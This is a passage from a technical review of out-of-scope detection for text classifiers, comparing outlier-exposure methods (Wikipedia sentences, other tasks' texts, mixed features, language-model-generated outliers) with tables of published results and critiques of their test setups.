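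The Wikipedia sentences helped some weaker classifiers. A convolutional network's recall rose from 25.6% to 39.7% when the two classes were balanced by adding Wikipedia sentences as outliers instead of by shrinking the in-scope sample. BERT's recall fell, as the table shows, and the recall of a network on top of fixed sentence vectors fell from 52.8% to 32.4%. An encoder that easily distinguishes encyclopaedia prose from requests may learn little else from such data, since only one in 60 of the outliers is a request.

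These experiments were not few-shot, because even the smaller version of the dataset had 50 training queries per intent. On that version, BERT detected 58.9% of out-of-scope queries with a threshold and 40.9% with the 151st class trained on 100 out-of-scope queries.

### Wikipedia and the customer's bill

Unrelated text is even less useful for detecting unseen classes from the same domain as the known ones. A question like "when is my bill due" almost never appears in Wikipedia, so r in the formula is close to zero and the ideal classifier's output for it does not change. A real network's output may change anyway, but the training data does not require this, because the network can reach a low loss by learning to tell articles from requests without learning to tell questions about a bill's due date from questions about its amount.

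Hendrycks and colleagues' image experiments fit this account. They trained a classifier on 365 scene types and used general photographs as outliers. Averaged over eight sets of unseen images, AUROC rose from 66.5% to 90.6%, but on 69 scene types outside the known classes it rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. A CIFAR-100 classifier also barely improved at detecting images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes (75.4% to 75.7%). However, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the same source of outliers improved from 87.9% to 93.3% at detecting CIFAR-100 images, so outlier exposure can help somewhat with similar classes.

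A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues shows how closely the training outliers have to match the unseen classes. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

Xu and colleagues held out classes from four text datasets and used Wikipedia sentences as outliers for a BERT classifier. Average AUROC rose from 71.1% to 74.6%, a gain of 3.5 points. In the 2018 experiments, where the test texts came from other datasets, the gain was 15 to 28 points. The models also differed, but the contrast is what we would expect from the formula.

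### Outliers from other tasks

A company that builds many classifiers can use the texts of one task as outliers for another. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019) tried this at IBM in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*, for assistants whose developers supply only a few examples per class. Their network learns from earlier tasks how to compare texts. It then assigns a text from a new task, without further training, to the class with the most similar prototype, which is the average feature vector of that class's examples.

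Each training episode rehearses this situation. The procedure picks a task and up to five of its classes, and averages 20 examples of each class into a prototype. It then draws one more text x from one of those classes, and an outlier x′ from a different task. With F as the cosine similarity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the network minimises the sum of three losses:

- cross-entropy for x, with 10 · F as the logit of each class;
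- max(0, F(x′, closest class) − 0.4);
- max(0, 0.8 − F(x, correct class)).

With cross-entropy alone, similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same loss as 0.5 and 0.1, although the second text resembles neither class much. The loss on the outlier depends on the absolute similarities. An outlier with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.3, and the penalty disappears only when both are at most 0.4. The network could remove the penalty by shrinking all similarities, so the last loss keeps known texts close to their own class.

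Tan and colleagues tested the method on two collections. In one, each task was to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in a product category, with 13 categories for training and four for testing. In the other, each task was a set of intents from a commercial assistant service, with 497 for training and 42 for testing. They report the equal error rate, the false acceptance rate at the threshold where it equals the fraction of known-class inputs rejected. The last column shows how many known-class inputs the system rejected or mislabelled at that threshold.

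| Collection | Outliers in training | Equal error rate | Known inputs mislabelled, nothing rejected | Known inputs rejected or mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | no | 46.5% | 7.3% | 47.6% |
| Amazon reviews | yes | 24.0% | 9.1% | 29.1% |
| Assistant queries | no | 26.9% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Assistant queries | yes | 24.1% | 29.6% | 40.8% |

The Amazon figures use 100 reviews per class, but the method worked almost as well with fewer. The equal error rate was 25.1% with five examples, 24.0% with ten and 23.4% with twenty, 18 to 21 points lower than without outliers. The number of examples matters little because the network learned what to reject from the earlier tasks, which had plenty of data.

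The Amazon test favours the method, however, because its unseen inputs were reviews of other products, the same kind of outlier used in training. It also counts a positive review of a different product as unseen, even though the review is still positive. The gain was only 2.8 points on the assistant queries, which are a fairer test because people had marked which ones were out of scope. Tan and colleagues point out that some of these assistants belong to similar businesses. A query borrowed from another bank's assistant may well fit one of this bank's intents, and the loss then trains the classifier to reject a text it should accept.

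### Mixed features and open-domain questions

Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, make some of their outliers from the known classes themselves. They take the feature vectors of two examples from different classes and mix them at random:

h = θ · h₁ + (1 − θ) · h₂, with θ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

If one example asks about a lost card and the other about a failed top-up, the mixture is a point between the two intents that doesn't correspond to any particular sentence. The other outliers are questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. The classifier trains on about 500 outliers of each kind per round, all labelled as one extra class. At test time, it rejects an input if every known class has a probability below 0.7.

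Each mixture combines two training examples, so it needs no outside text, but the mixtures only fill the space between known classes, where MSP already does fairly well. They don't reach the region beyond a known class, where MSP fails. The SQuAD questions might reach that region, but they are general-knowledge questions with little connection to banking.

The setting with the fewest labels used 20% of them, about 20 examples per intent on CLINC150 and 22 on BANKING77. The table gives F1 on BANKING77, first on known classes and then on unseen inputs.

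| Known-class share | 20% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.2%, 92.8% | 90.8%, 95.6% |
| 50% | 79.8%, 88.3% | 90.3%, 92.9% |
| 75% | 79.4%, 87.6% | 90.1%, 90.5% |

These are high figures for so few labels, but the test was easier than usual. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the BANKING77 test set, and most of those queries have nothing to do with banking. At the 25% share, a system that rejected every input would have an F1 of 90.3% on unseen inputs.

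It is also unclear how much the outliers contributed. F1 on unseen inputs was usually 95% to 98% on BANKING77 and CLINC150 even with ten outliers of each kind, the smallest number tested. The encoders clearly mattered. DROID combines two, one of which was first trained on unlabelled CLINC150 queries. Replacing that encoder with a general-purpose version lowered F1 at the 25% share with 20% of the labels to 56.3% on known classes and 86.8% on unseen inputs. Rejecting every input would have scored higher on unseen inputs.

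The comparison with earlier methods needs similar caution. With all labels and 25% of the classes known, DROID's F1 on unseen banking inputs was 96.6%, ten points above the best earlier method. But the published MSP results for CLINC150 and StackOverflow are identical, so at least one set is wrong. The StackOverflow figure for KNN-contrastive learning also matches the 15.3% in the 2026 comparison of multi-cluster boundaries. Both figures may come from the same older experiments. If so, the earlier methods' tests did not include the easy additional queries.

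Rashwan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 using validation sets that contain 221 open-domain questions, so their description of it as tuned on known classes only cannot be quite right. Without those questions, the best threshold would have been zero, because rejecting inputs never improves accuracy on known classes.

### Classes named by a language model

Xu and colleagues' method, Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning (CoNAL), shows a language model the known labels and has it continue the list with likely new classes. For news articles labelled "world", "sports" and "technology", it might add "health" or "entertainment". The method then uses a thesaurus to remove synonyms of the known labels. Next, a language model receives one example of each known class and writes a text for one of the new labels, so that the text looks like the real data but concerns a different subject. Given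 a bank's intents, such a model might well propose "exchange rate" and write a customer's question about it, which no Wikipedia sentence would resemble.

The classifier then trains on 100,000 of these texts with a contrastive loss instead of the uniform target. For each pair of a known example x and a generated text x′, the additional loss is

max(0, MSP(x′) − MSP(x)).

If the known example has an MSP of 0.6 and the generated text has 0.8, the loss is 0.2. If the known example has 0.9 instead, the loss is zero and the generated text can stay at 0.8. The loss therefore penalizes the classifier only when the generated text has the higher MSP, while ordinary outlier exposure would keep pushing the generated text's MSP towards 1/K.

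Xu and colleagues tested this on question types (TREC-10), news topics (AGNews), emotions in tweets, and relations between people or organisations named in a sentence (TACRED). The study is not few-shot, since even the smallest dataset had about 2,800 training examples. Their main measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. For the ten queries to the bank's assistant, the average over the ten levels was 79%, and a perfect ordering would have given 94%.

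| Method | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 89.2% | 87.9% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Uniform target, Wikipedia | 92.6% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Uniform target, generated texts | 83.6% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| CoNAL | 94.3% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| Uniform target, real texts of the held-out classes | 96.5% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 95.7% |

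CoNAL gained 3.0 points over MSP and 1.6 over outlier exposure with Wikipedia. The last row shows what either method could achieve with perfect outliers. On TACRED, CoNAL's AUROC was 50.9%, no better than chance, yet its average accuracy was 91.1%. Both figures are possible only if inputs from unseen classes were fairly rare. Xu and colleagues give the share of such inputs as about 80%, but at that share the accuracy ceiling would limit the average to 52%.

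The test may also slightly favour the generated classes. Xu and colleagues removed the exact names of the held-out classes from the list, but left closely related names. With "sadness" held out, the model still wrote tweets for "despair" and "disappointment". They argue that a developer would welcome such lucky guesses, which is true, but emotions and news topics are easier to guess than new requests from a bank's customers.

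### Mislabelled outliers

Generated texts often belong to a known class. Xu and colleagues read a sample for AGNews and found that only 41% came from new classes, while about half belonged to known ones. Since 82% of the generated labels were new, the main problem was that the texts often did not match their labels. The texts were written by GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, and current models would probably follow the requested label more reliably. On TREC-10, where the known classes are as broad as "entity", more than half of the generated labels fell inside a known class.

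Such mistakes teach a classifier trained with a uniform target to be unsure about members of its own classes. Accuracy on known TREC-10 classes fell from 96.6% to 71.3%, while CoNAL kept it at 96.4%. When the outliers were real texts from the held-out classes, the uniform target lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on this dataset and led to better rejection than the contrastive loss. The large drop in accuracy therefore comes from combining a uniform target with mislabelled outliers.

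The problem grows as labelled examples become scarcer. Xu and colleagues cut the AGNews training set to as few as 30 examples, about ten for each of three known classes, and kept all 100,000 generated texts. The uniform target lowered accuracy on known classes by as much as 35 points. With fewer than 3,000 training examples, it also made the detection of unseen classes worse than training without outliers. The contrastive loss lowered accuracy by less than ten points at the smallest training sizes and did not lower it with 1,000 or more examples.

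The ideal classifier in the formula would lose no accuracy, because mislabelled outliers lower its confidence without changing which class it chooses. A real classifier has to generalise from its 30 known examples, and almost any new article will be closer to one of the 100,000 generated texts than to any of those examples. A few-shot developer could generate fewer texts. On the full TREC-10 set, the uniform target did harm when there were more than about 100 generated texts, whereas 1,000 were enough for CoNAL to beat MSP on all four datasets.

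In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) generated texts with a stronger model, Llama 3 70B, and trained Llama 2 13B with these texts as a third class beside two known ones. One classifier separated toxic from harmless online comments, and another separated harmful from acceptable chatbot replies. The table shows accuracy on known texts and the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of them.

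| Known texts and unseen texts | False acceptance, MSP | False acceptance, generated outliers | False acceptance, real outliers | Known accuracy, MSP | Known accuracy, generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, school mathematics | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Comments, statements from another toxicity dataset | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Replies, school mathematics | 91.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
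| Replies, two other kinds of harm | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% | 83.5% | 68.9% |

Generated outliers worked perfectly against mathematics problems. When the unseen texts were replies with other kinds of harm, the model trained on generated outliers still accepted more than half of them, and its accuracy fell by almost 15 points. Real outliers lowered accuracy by ten points in the same test, so mislabelled texts cannot explain all of the loss. Abbas and colleagues blame the similarity between known and unseen replies. The label "harmful" arguably fits those unseen replies, just as "toxic" fits many statements in the other toxicity dataset.

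Accuracy on the known classes differs from row to row, so each pair evidently had its own model. A developer who does not know whether to expect mathematics or new kinds of harm would have to cover both at once, which the pairs do not test.

### Gains at particular levels of coverage

An average over all coverage levels doesn't show at which levels a method helps. At full coverage, CoNAL's accuracy on known classes was within 0.2 points of MSP's, so its average gain of 3.0 points must come from lower coverage, with larger gains at some levels. Outlier exposure with Wikipedia sentences follows the same pattern. Outlier exposure with generated texts and a uniform target would reduce the number of correct answers on TREC-10 by about a quarter if the system rejected nothing.

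For other methods, the published error rates are enough to calculate accuracy at one level of coverage. Half of Tan and colleagues' Amazon test texts and 29% of their assistant queries came from unseen classes. The table's figures for Abbas and colleagues' experiments are calculated assuming that 20% of the texts come from unseen classes and that the classifier labels accepted texts from known classes as accurately as all texts from known classes.

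| Test | Without outliers: coverage, accuracy | With outliers: coverage, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 50%, 52% | 50%, 71% |
| Assistant queries | 60%, 66% | 61%, 69% |
| Comments, other toxicity dataset | 95%, 74% | 79%, 86% |
| Replies, two other kinds of harm | 94%, 68% | 87%, 60% |

In the last row, generated outliers reduce both coverage and accuracy. The system accepts fewer unseen replies, but it mislabels so many more known ones that total errors rise. Generated outliers would reduce total errors only if about half of all replies came from unseen classes. This comparison may overstate the harm, because the published accuracy could also count as errors the known replies that the model put in the third class.

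The assistant queries are the closest of these tests to a bank's situation, and the gain there is three points at about 60% coverage. Tan and colleagues report only that threshold, and Rashwan and colleagues report F1 rather than accuracy at each coverage. Xu and colleagues' test with 30 examples is about ten-shot, but it measures known-class accuracy and AUROC. These results therefore don't show how outlier exposure changes a few-shot classifier's accuracy at 80% or 90% coverage, where a bank would want to operate.

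### Shifted inputs and a softer target

Training for low confidence can also harm inputs that belong to a known class but look unusual. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 and another with outlier exposure, then changed the appearance of the test images without changing their classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than ten points. It improved the detection of most sets of unseen classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. A comparable input to a bank's text classifier would be a lost-card report written in slang or with many typing errors. It is uncertain whether text classifiers lose as much accuracy, but they may have the same tendency, since the 2018 film-review classifier learned to give low confidence to other people's reviews.

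In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that a uniform target treats an outlier as equally unlike every known class. If the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus should look more like a truck than a cat or dog. They replace the uniform target with the classifier's own prediction at a higher temperature, softmax(v/T), and learn T during training. For the outlier with logits (2, 0), a temperature of 4 gives a target of 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. If training treats that target as fixed, the gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.26. Repeated steps would still lead to a uniform output if nothing opposed them, so the softer target mainly makes the gradient smaller.

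That could help with mislabelled outliers, since a generated text that is actually about a lost card would interfere less with recognising that intent. However, Wan and colleagues tested on images, and the gains were modest where the unseen classes resembled the known ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the false acceptance rate fell from 19.8% to 17.4% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, from 30.7% to 30.1% with CIFAR-100, and from 52.6% to 50.8% with 200 classes of ImageNet.
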